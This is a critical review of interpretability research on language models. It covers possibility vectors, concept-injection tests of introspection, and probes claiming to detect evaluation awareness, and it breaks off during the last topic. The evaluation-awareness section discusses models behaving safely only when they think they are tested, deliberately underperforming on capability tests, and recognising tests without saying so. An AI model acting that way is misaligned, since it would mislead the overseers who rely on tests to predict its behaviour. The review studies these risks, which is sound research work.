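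Lepori and colleagues asked whether difference vectors could predict people's answers about individual sentences. They scored each sentence on three vectors and trained a simple statistical model to turn the scores into the share of people choosing each category. These examples use Gemma-2-9B and sentences by Goulding and colleagues, each beginning "Someone is about to":

| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from probability |
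|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors also did better than probability across the full sets of sentences. They supplied three numbers for each sentence and probability supplied only one, but three random vectors or three principal components also did worse than these vectors. But the statistical model learned from people's answers how much weight to give each score, so its success doesn't show that Gemma separates impossible events from improbable ones at the same point people do.

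### Imageability, grammaticality and other correlates

To find out what the vectors measure, Lepori and colleagues compared sentences' scores with human ratings, including ratings of 2,000 varied sentences from another study. Scores on the probable–improbable vector correlated mainly with how likely people thought an event was. Scores on the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with how easy a sentence was to picture and how much it brought to mind physical objects or places. The improbable–impossible vector was harder to interpret because its scores correlated with likelihood, imageability, grammaticality and whether the sentence made sense.

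Imageability is plausibly part of how people judge possibility. Philosophers since Hume have treated what we can conceive as a guide to what is possible, and people may decide whether something could happen by trying to imagine it. But the sentences used to make the vectors also have a confound. The inconceivable ones put an abstract word where the sentence needs something concrete, as in baking a cake inside a sigh, and abstract things are hard to picture. Abstract nouns can't be the whole explanation, though, because the laptop and teacher sentences use concrete ones.

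Possibility and imageability can come apart, so a crossed design could separate them:

| | Easy to picture | Hard to picture |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A cow jumped over a log. | The company lost its tax exemption. |
| Impossible | A cow jumped over the moon. | The company repaid its loan a year before it was founded. |

If a vector grouped the tax exemption with the impossible events and the moon with the possible ones, it would be measuring imageability. I would count that as a confound even if people often use imagination to judge possibility, because the tax exemption is possible however hard it is to picture.

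Grammaticality is more clearly a confound, since a badly formed sentence can describe an ordinary event. The four main kinds of sentence are all grammatical, so grammaticality can't explain how the vectors sort them, but the vectors might be responding to a general sign that something is wrong. Li and Kim provide some evidence that models distinguish whether a sentence is grammatical from whether the event it describes is possible. Their grammaticality classifiers lost an average of only about one percentage point of accuracy on sentences that combined verbs with the wrong kinds of noun. The reverse test would be to scramble a sentence about an ordinary event and see whether its score on the improbable–impossible vector moves towards "impossible".

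Vectors for related concepts can overlap considerably. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) compared vectors for whether an argument is valid with vectors for whether a statement is plausible. In two Qwen models, their cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. A vector named after one concept may therefore partly measure the other.

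### Before and after the last word

The two methods measure the model at different points in a sentence. A model assigns a probability to "brake" after processing only "The car was given a parking ticket by the". Lepori and colleagues read its activations at the full stop, after it has processed "brake". A model could therefore represent a completed sentence as impossible without having given the impossible word a low probability beforehand.

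Labelled examples help difference vectors pick out a small difference, which is the same advantage that probes have over prediction error in video models. A word's probability, by contrast, reflects topic, frequency, grammar and everything else that affects what people write next.

None of this shows that a model uses what a vector measures. Lepori and colleagues tested for such use by adding difference vectors to the activations of two small models as the models generated text. With the impossible vector added, Gemma-2-2B completed "Someone fed the child with a" using "song", "video game" and "snake". But with the inconceivable vector added, Llama-3.2-3B completed "Someone hit the ball with a" using "hammer", "bat" and "club", all of which are possible.

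On average, the continuations' surprisal was lowest with no added vector and rose with the improbable, impossible and inconceivable vectors, in that order. But any large disturbance might make a model write less predictable text, and the baseline had no added vector rather than a random one of the same size. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, which seems right.

Punzo and colleagues have stronger evidence about use, though for a narrower distinction. They swapped activations between sentences such as "inspected by the" and "flooded by the" to find the connections that lead a model to predict a word for a person or for a thing. Between 2% and 13% of the connections were enough to recover at least 85% of the difference in the output, and disabling the 20 most important ones nearly eliminated that difference. Information about the verb was present in the earliest layer but became closely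 tied to the choice of next word only in later layers, so a distinction can be readable in a layer where it has little direct effect on the output.

These circuits often failed when both the sentences and the expected answers changed, even though the full models could still do the task. They explain part of how the models handle people and things in one kind of sentence. They come only from pairs the models got right, so they can't explain the models' failures.

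### Asking models, and asking people

Asking a model whether an event is possible avoids the problems of using sentence probability but introduces others. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, asked Gemma 3 4B to label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It labeled 55% correctly. It flagged 63 of the 68 problematic statements, but also 10 of the 17 coherent ones, and it labeled half of the plain contradictions as paradoxes. This looks more like anomaly detection than a grasp of what makes a statement impossible.

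A classifier trained on the same model's activations separated coherent from problematic statements with a balanced accuracy of 79%, compared with 67% for the model's own answers. Statement length and wording predicted the labels barely better than chance. But every coherent statement was a control Lee wrote to accompany a problematic one, so the classifier may have picked up some other difference between the two groups.

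*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on how plausible events are. In one set of events, a goalkeeper, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a football with their hands on the pitch. The best model was right on only 57% of the "somewhat implausible" cases, such as the hockey player. People also disagreed most about cases near the boundary. Even the ballerina could catch the ball, so this result doesn't show how well the models recognise impossible events.

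Young children make mistakes about possibility too, often calling improbable events impossible. Hu, Sosa and Ullman found that one model, OLMo, also learned to distinguish improbable events from impossible ones later than it learned to distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones. Adults' average ratings of Vega-Mendoza's sentences correctly put the possible events above the impossible ones, but those adults judged finished sentences, whereas the models in Michaelov's study predicted words.

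Relatedness also affects human predictions. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment by Metusalem and others in which people read a story about a visit to an art museum. The narrator gets in after waiting in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". People were equally unlikely to suggest "painting" or "toothbrush" as an ending, but while reading they anticipated "painting" more strongly. A model that gives "medication" a higher probability than "guest" may be making a similar mistake, which a person would correct when asked. No published study appears to have asked the strongest models of 2026 directly about Vega-Mendoza's hard pairs, which would show whether they correct it too.

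## Detecting a concept injected into a model's activations

Lepori and colleagues added vectors to a model's activations to see what it would write next. In concept injection, researchers also add a vector, but then ask the model whether it notices. If they add a vector for bread and the model says it detects a thought about bread, it seems to have recognised a concept in its own processing. But it may have registered only that something was unusual, and named bread because the vector makes that word more likely.

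Earlier tests of whether models can report their internal states had a simpler flaw, in that a model could succeed without any access to its activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, for example, asked models to predict labels calculated from the models' own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained a classifier on the same labels but gave it only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome". It did about as well as the models or better. Concept injection avoids this flaw because the model reads the same text whether or not a researcher adds a vector.

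### How injection works

The details vary between studies, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Make a vector for the concept by subtraction, much as Lepori and colleagues did, using a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and either neutral prompts or prompts about other words.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. While it processes the question, add the vector at the chosen layer.
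4. Compare its answers with those from control trials, in which nobody adds anything.

The injection itself is a simple sum:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

If the activations were (0.5, 2), the vector (1, −0.5) and the strength 4, the new activations would be (4.5, 0). Real models have thousands of these numbers at each layer. A model usually doesn't report a weak injection, and a very strong one makes it write nonsense, so researchers try many combinations of layer and strength.

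### Lindsey's experiments with Claude

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models on 50 words. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept and claimed to detect a thought *before* mentioning that concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic's publicly released models never claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may perform differently.

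The rule about order is needed because a model can also read its own answer. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal mental state, and then reversed its answer. The rule excludes cases like this, but it doesn't show how the model finds the right word after reporting a detection. A vector can also put a word into an answer without any detection. After an injection of "ocean", the model said it detected no thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

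Lindsey tested several other explanations for the models' claims of detection. Injection might simply make a model say yes more often, but it did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions. Injecting "bread" might also make a model more likely to talk about bread, and the model might claim to detect a thought because answering yes is the only way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore told the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread after a no as well. The model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

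The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the results either. When random vectors were scaled to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. It reported injections more often with concept vectors at strength 2, which were a quarter as long. The model's sensitivity therefore depends on the vector's direction.

Subtracting a concept's vector, at a suitable strength, led to detection about as often as adding it. This is evidence against the model recognising the concept, which the previous result might suggest. The result of subtracting "bread" has no obvious meaning, and the words the model named on these trials showed no clear pattern.

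Lindsey suggests that the model may have an anomaly detection mechanism, which responds when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. He isn't surprised that a model names the right concept after detecting an injection, since models with an added vector tend to talk about its concept anyway. Because Opus 4.1 did better with some concepts, especially abstract ones such as justice and betrayal, than with others, he thinks the mechanism may cover only certain directions. Similarly, a smoke alarm may respond faster to a flaming fire than to a smouldering one, although it makes the same noise for both.

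### Why so many wrong guesses are "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models can tell that something unusual has happened without knowing what. These are their main results, averaged over several strengths:

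| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Highest rate of correct naming | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Claims of detection without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The rates exclude incoherent answers. Qwen's detection and naming rates peak at different layers, so dividing one peak by the other would not give the share of detections in which it named the right concept. In Llama, both rates peak at layer 30, where it named the right concept in about two fifths of its detections. The control samples are small. A model that falsely claimed to detect a concept 9% of the time would have about a 6% chance of making no false claims in 30 trials.

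A correct guess is weak evidence that the model recognized the concept, because the injected vector makes the right word more likely anyway. Wrong guesses are more informative. A near miss, such as "dog" for "wolf", could suggest partial recognition. But 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", and an answer that stays the same whatever the researchers inject carries no information about the concept.

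The grading method limits what the wrong guesses can show. Lederman and Mahowald had another model, Claude 3 Haiku, grade the answers and told it to accept anything closely related, such as "weather" for lightning or "animal" for deer. Most near misses would therefore have counted as correct, and the guesses marked wrong would almost all have been unrelated to the injected concept. The stronger evidence is that few guesses were right even with this lenient grading, and that most of the wrong ones were the same word. Near misses would not have proved recognition, because a vector for bread probably makes "cake" more likely too, but their rarity is evidence against it.

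Qwen's wrong guesses were also more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, even when guesses of "apple" were excluded. This shows that Qwen favors certain words, but a model with that bias could still guess a word related to the injected concept, such as "judge" for "justice". Testing whether each guess is closer in meaning to the concept injected on that trial than to one from another trial chosen at random would show directly whether the guesses depend on the concept.

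"Apple" may be Qwen's default answer when it has no information. When asked to "Name a word" without any injection, it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. But this explanation doesn't fit Llama, which gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% for the same request and still guesses it more often than any other wrong word. Similarly, Lindsey found that a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals sometimes claimed to detect a thought when he had injected nothing, and its most common guesses were "apple" and "elephant".

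### Separating detection from naming

If detecting a thought and naming it are separate processes, it should be possible to change one without much effect on the other. Lederman and Mahowald tried to show this in three ways.

In the first, they made the injected word visible. Before the question, the model normally replies "Ok." to the explanation of the experiment. They replaced this reply with the injected word, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. In Qwen, this priming raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1% to 23.8%, at layer 35) and detection by up to 11.4 points (from 22.7% to 34.1%, at layer 75). Llama showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Qwen's unprimed detection rate peaks at 36.6% in this comparison, well below the 53.9% reported earlier in the paper, so the two sets of figures may have been calculated differently.

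A model can name a primed word by rereading its own reply. The result shows that naming can come from the text, but not how a model names a concept absent from the text. The primed word was also always the injected one. A crossed version would inject "bread" after the reply "Chair." If the model then said the thought was about a chair, it would be relying on the text, while "bread" would show that the vector still had an influence.

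When primed without an injection, neither model claimed to detect a thought, even though it had apparently just produced an irrelevant word. This result is harder to dismiss because it shows that an oddity in the text is not always enough to make a model answer yes.

In the second test, the researchers stopped adding the vector once Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. This suggests that many correct names come from the vector's continued influence on each new word. But at layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. These include the layers where detection was strongest and where the controls for yes-bias best support it. The vector's effects may have lasted through the rest of the answer, or Qwen may already have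 had the information it needed to name the concept.

The third test measured when Qwen made its guess. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct guesses appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. If Qwen identified the concept when it detected the injection, correct guesses should appear as early as wrong ones. The delay is consistent with the vector gradually pushing the answer away from "apple", but a model might also need longer to work out a concept it had only partly registered.

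### Does injection just make the model say yes?

A model could appear to detect an injection only because the injection makes it more likely to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald first checked this with 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Without an injection, Qwen answered no to 18 of them. With an injection, it said yes less than 3% of the time to 17 of those 18. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which it said yes 22.7% of the time.

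These questions don't resemble the one about injected thoughts, which comes after a long explanation and a promise that the answer is yes on half of the trials. The researchers therefore wrote new questions in that format. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it could feel its hands and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed more often to detect thoughts injected into itself, about 30% to 60% of the time in this range of settings. So injection biases Qwen towards answering yes to this kind of question, but the bias measured by these controls accounts for only part of the detection rate.

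In another control, Qwen received an injection and read a transcript in which a researcher asked a different model whether it detected a thought. Qwen then had to say whether that model had received an injection, though the transcript contained no evidence either way. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself, which makes its reports about itself at those layers hard to trust. At a few early layers, it said yes much more often about itself than about the other model.

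In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They later changed the transcript to describe a conversation with Qwen itself, and the early-layer detection rate was still low. The two original prompts differed in length as well as in which model they asked about, and length seems to have caused much of the gap. With a short prompt about another model, Qwen answered yes far more often than with the long one, though often still less than when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald now have little confidence in their original conclusion.

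Even in the better controls, the control claims are less plausible than the claim that a vector was injected. A language model is unlikely to have hands, but researchers can inject vectors into its activations. If injection makes a model less confident in its answers, the model might accept the plausible claim more often than the absurd ones without detecting anything. A fairer control question would ask whether the researcher had switched off some of the model's neurons, which is just as possible but would be false in these trials.

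The final answer may also hide some of the signal. The researchers estimated what the model would answer if it stopped at each layer. On trials where the models denied detecting anything, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, before later layers reversed this. On the unrelated questions, injection instead pushed the models towards "no". But those questions had also failed to reveal the bias in the final answers. Repeating the measurement with the question about hands would show whether the hidden "yes" is specific to injected thoughts.

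### Pushing the concept through the prompt alone

If the only trials are normal ones and ones with an injection, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that could detect only that its state was unusual would get every answer right. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials that emphasized the concept in the prompt without altering the activations, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything was about sushi.

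They first let models answer only that the researcher had injected a thought or had done nothing. The table shows how often three of the models said a thought had been injected.

| | Normal trials | Injected trials | Prompt-only trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma claimed an injection more than four times as often when the concept came from the prompt as when it came from a real injection. It never claimed an injection on a normal trial, so an experimenter who didn't run the prompt trials might credit it with weak but reliable detection. Qwen 2.5's results can't be used to test the hypothesis because it never detected an injection.

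Gemma's false claims may instead have come from its instructions. The prompts also told the model to bring up the concept in every response, but the question invited it to name a concept only if it believed that the researcher had injected one, so claiming an injection let it follow the prompt. Lindsey controlled for this by letting the model name a concept whichever answer it gave, and the same change in wording would help here. The model also had only two answers available, and "injected" may have seemed the closer description of a prompt full of references to sushi.

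A second version of the test added the missing answer option, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one of the two wordings Singh and colleagues used.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected the concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Pushed it through the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

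Llama detected most injections, but it attributed them to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. It reported an injection on 40.2% of injected trials and 17.3% of prompt-only ones, but much of this difference arises because it was more likely to report any manipulation at all after a real injection. Among the trials where it reported a manipulation, it classified the manipulation as an injection 52% of the time after an injection and 38% after a manipulated prompt. This difference is modest, and results varied widely between concepts.

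These figures support generic anomaly detection better than awareness of an injection, but Llama's other mistakes make it a poor model for this test. On prompt-only trials, the evidence was written in plain English at the start of the prompt, and Llama still answered 55% of the time that nothing had happened. A model that misses a manipulation in its own prompt may not understand the question well enough for its answers to show what it can detect in its activations. The smaller Llama's answers were close to random guessing among the three options.

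The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues reported their most accurate settings, which in their main experiment were injections at layers 2 to 8. A large model has barely begun to process the text at layer 2, so adding a vector there may be much like changing the text itself. Lindsey had his best results about two thirds of the way through the model, where an injection might be easier to distinguish from a prompt. Repeating the three-answer test at that depth, with a stronger model, would be a fairer way to assess the claim that models detect injections as such.

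The prompt-only trials also fill just one of the two gaps in the original design:

| | State fits the context | State is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | normal trial | prompt-only trial |
| Injection | bread injected during a passage about baking | bread injected during an unrelated question |

In the lower-left cell, the injected concept fits the text. A model that detects only anomalies should miss many of these injections, while one that detects the injection itself should report them about as often as those in the lower-right cell. The injection strength would need careful adjustment, because a large enough vector is unusual in any context.

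### Evidence that the content matters

Another of Lindsey's experiments gives better evidence that a model can use the content of an injected vector. He asked Opus 4.1 what word came to mind when it read a sentence, and forced its reply to be "bread", which was unrelated to the sentence. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the reply an accident. It was more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread" if he had injected the bread vector while it read the sentence. Injecting a different word's vector did not have this effect, so the effect wasn't caused by the mere presence of an injection. Injecting the bread vector after the forced reply did not have the same effect either.

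Here, the model's answer depended on whether the vector matched the word, and a tendency to say "bread" doesn't obviously explain a judgment about whether a reply was deliberate. But the model may not have recognised an earlier thought of its own. The vector could have worked like a hint, making the sentence seem to be about bread and "bread" a natural response to it. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, but this only shows that it hadn't lost track of the words. Adding a real mention of baking to the text would show whether an ordinary hint has the same effect.

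*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models also have access to a concept's content after an injection has ended. As Lederman and Mahowald describe it, the vector leaves a trace in the stored calculations that a model uses as it writes, and this trace distinguishes the injected concept from others on a list. They reply that the information may persist without the model recognising it as an injected thought, because the injection may only have made the concept more likely to come up.

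Singh and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa raised detection to 95.5% by training a model for the task. This shows that a model can learn to use the traces an injection leaves, but the training may have created a new mechanism for doing so. Even without special training, behaviour is limited evidence about the mechanism. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could be accurate without representing those activations as the model's own. Singh and colleagues therefore ask for evidence from inside the model, and cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, as a first step.

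The best-supported claim is that some models can report a disturbance in their processing when nothing in the text indicates one. For Opus 4.1, the evidence comes from few trials. For Qwen, the claim holds only at some layers and after allowing for a considerable bias towards answering yes. There is little evidence that these models can distinguish an injection from other causes of an unusual state. It is also doubtful that they recognise the injected concept when they name it, because the vector would make the correct name more likely even if they did not recognise it.

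A researcher could test this last claim more directly by giving the model a list of concepts after the same injection. On some trials, the researcher would ask which concept on the list had been injected, and on others would simply ask the model to pick one. If the model chose the injected concept equally often in both cases, its answers could be explained by the vector making that concept more likely to be chosen, whatever the question. If it chose the concept much more often when asked about the injection, that would be the first good sign that it was using the injected content to answer the question.

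## Probes that claim to show a model recognises a test

Safety researchers test a model before its release to predict how it will behave afterwards. The prediction may be wrong if the model can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The model might refuse harmful requests only when it takes them for a test, or deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous skills.

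If a model says it is being tested when asked, that doesn't show it had already recognised the test, because the question itself suggests one. Waiting for the model to mention a test unprompted is also unreliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Researchers have therefore looked for recognition in models' activations, using probes like those others have trained to detect physical possibility.

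### How the probes work

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They built their main probe from about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each paired once with the answer yes and once with no. They computed a difference vector, or direction, from the activations for "yes" and "no", much as Lepori and colleagues did, and used it to score new prompts.

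Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each prompt as testing or deployment, meaning ordinary use. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random test prompt scores as more test-like than a random deployment prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The probe also classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four sets of deception tests as test-like, and the researchers concluded that such tests may already look artificial to models.

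Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They report that the signal grows with model size according to a power law. But they left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. Changing the template that formats a conversation also substantially lowered the score of the one model they tested this on.

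A high AUROC shows that two sets of prompts differ in a way that affects the model's activations. The claim that the model represents this difference as one between being tested and being used is stronger, and the claim that its behaviour depends on that representation is stronger still.

### Crossing context with format

Test items and user prompts usually differ in format as well as purpose. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which people chatting with a model seldom write. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates the two with a crossed design, which combines each format with each purpose. One probe was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual user prompts, and another on all four combinations. The last two columns give the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

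| Format | Context | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Test | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual | Test | Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Benchmark | Ordinary use | ShareGPT user prompts, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual | Ordinary use | ShareGPT user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe's output tracked format almost perfectly and did not vary with context. Neither length nor formal language explains this. Devbunova had matched the two training sets for length, and giving user prompts an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

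The result may not apply to Nguyen's main probe, which came from yes-or-no answers instead of this contrast. The standard probe may also have been right about the rewritten prompts. A person who received a user's question with four answer options added would probably take it for a test. Devbunova's label records where the question came from, so a model that made the same reasonable guess would count as mistaken.

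### What the improved probe may have learned

Training on all four combinations cut the error on rewritten user prompts from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that this probe learned the underlying concept. But each combination has its own source, and the held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. The probe could have learned to recognise exam questions and MuTual dialogues, and to treat everything else as ordinary use. It could also have separated real exam questions from rewritten user prompts by the style of DeepSeek-V3, which rewrote them.

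The perfect score on casual test items makes this more likely. MuTual tests reasoning about a whole dialogue, but Devbunova used only the opening line of each one. A single line of conversation usually gives no sign that anyone is being tested, so a probe that labels every one a test has probably learned what MuTual dialogues look like. For the same reason, the standard probe's score of 0% on these lines is weak evidence that it failed. A better check would train the probe on some datasets and test it on others, with new sources for all four cells.

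Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. The improved probe may not detect a general concept of testing, or the model may not recognise these prompts as tests. The dataset labels can't show which explanation is correct.

These results all come from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026) asked 32 models to classify Devbunova's prompts instead of training probes. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed prompts. Reliance on format is therefore not limited to one model, although these scores depend on the same questionable labels.

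### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the tasks identical and changed only the words around them. Six introductions presented the task as a test, such as a trial monitored by an oversight team, and six presented it as ordinary use, such as a private chat. Pairing each test introduction with each ordinary one gave 36 pairs, and each pair produced a probe direction for each of ten models.

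If all the directions measured recognition of a test, they should be nearly the same. Two directions built from the same pair of introductions, but with different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37. That is far above zero, so the directions share something. It could be the idea of being tested, but it could also be another difference that the pairs have in common, such as official language in one introduction and a waiting user in the other.

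The wording also changed the apparent effect of model size. The table shows three pairs with the same introduction about an oversight team. Each score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, the same measure as in the scaling study.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
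| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

These correlations use only four models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, so a fifth model could change them. Noël found similar slopes when scoring each pair on separate halves of the prompts, so the correlations are not just noise from the choice of prompts. Two other model families also produced correlations of both signs. In each of the three families, most wordings gave a positive correlation (21 of 36 for Qwen2.5), which weakly supports the claim that the signal grows with model size.

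### Reanalysing the published results

Noël then examined the SAD prompts that most of these studies use to score their probes. A classifier that used only the words in each prompt, and no language model, separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Most of the test prompts are multiple-choice questions with words such as "choices", while the ordinary ones are requests with words such as "write". Nguyen and colleagues had checked length and special characters, which are much weaker clues. The word classifier was trained on SAD's labels and Nguyen's probe was not, so this result shows that an easy shortcut exists but not that the probe used it.

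The same shortcut weakens a result that Nayan and colleagues offer as evidence of a real representation. They trained a probe on SAD prompts and tested it on reworded versions of other SAD prompts. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though one model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. If the rewording kept enough of the telltale words, a word classifier might have done as well.

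The scoring rule can also make a meaningless direction look good. The score is the distance from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7, and choosing the best of dozens of layers gives any direction many chances to score well. Noël measured this with data from Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. Randomly swapping "yes" and "no" within the question pairs gave a direction that no longer stood for anything, yet it reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores in eight comparisons across four models.

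Manek reported that the layer with the strongest signal changes with model size. Noël found that resampling the prompts typically moved this layer across 26% of the network, and by as much as 83%, so the data can't establish where the peak is. Chaudhary's correlation between score and model size held up better, falling only from 0.600 to 0.561 after correction for the choice of the best layer. But Noël did not run the check with swapped answers on the models behind this correlation, some of which are very large.

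Chaudhary and Manek found opposite relationships with size, and Noël attributes the disagreement to wording because both correlations fall within the range from the 36 pairs. This shows only that wording could cause such a disagreement. From their published descriptions, both studies seem to have used versions of Nguyen's yes-or-no questions. They tested mostly different models, and unreported data-processing choices may also have mattered. In a separate comparison of 12 ways to carry out the published method, Noël found that these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores, more than any other single factor.

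### Do larger models rely less on format?

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes that small models recognise tests by their format and larger ones by reasoning about the situation. Chaudhary was also first author of the scaling study. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models to classify 400 prompts and explain their answers, and another model sorted the explanations into categories. The table combines these categories into two groups and leaves out explanations that fitted neither.

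| Model | Formatting or artificial details | Reasoning about purpose, or recalling a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 69.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 37.0% |

The trend is clear, but even the largest models cited surface features in most of their explanations. The last column also includes explanations that recall a benchmark, which isn't reasoning about context either. Without them, the column's highest figure drops from 37.0% to 19.5%. A larger model may also just write better explanations. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

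They also estimated how much each word or part of a word contributed to the classification. The 5% that contributed most accounted for about 70% of the total in Phi-3 Mini and 45% in Phi-3 Medium. They take this as evidence that the larger model uses more of the context. However, a format can spread across a whole prompt, and a single word can reveal the prompt's purpose, so the share contributed by the top few words is a poor measure of reliance on format.

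Singh and Chaudhary's claim doesn't directly conflict with Noël's, because it is based on explanations and word contributions rather than a comparison of probe scores. But their probe results illustrate Noël's concern about choosing the best layer. In Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC was 0.79 at layer 16 and 0.46 at layer 17.

A more direct test would compare models of several sizes from one family on prompts that vary format and context independently, and Nayan's data come closest to this. If the models that detect tests best relied on understanding context, they should keep their advantage when format no longer helps. But across Nayan's models, scores on ordinary transcripts and on Devbunova's prompts were not significantly correlated (−0.18). This counts against a general shift from format to context, at least among models of up to 32 billion parameters.

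### Recognising a test and acting on it

To validate a probe, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to identify these prompts by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The marker appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but only 0.1% when the prompt said it was not an evaluation, so the marker depends on more than format.

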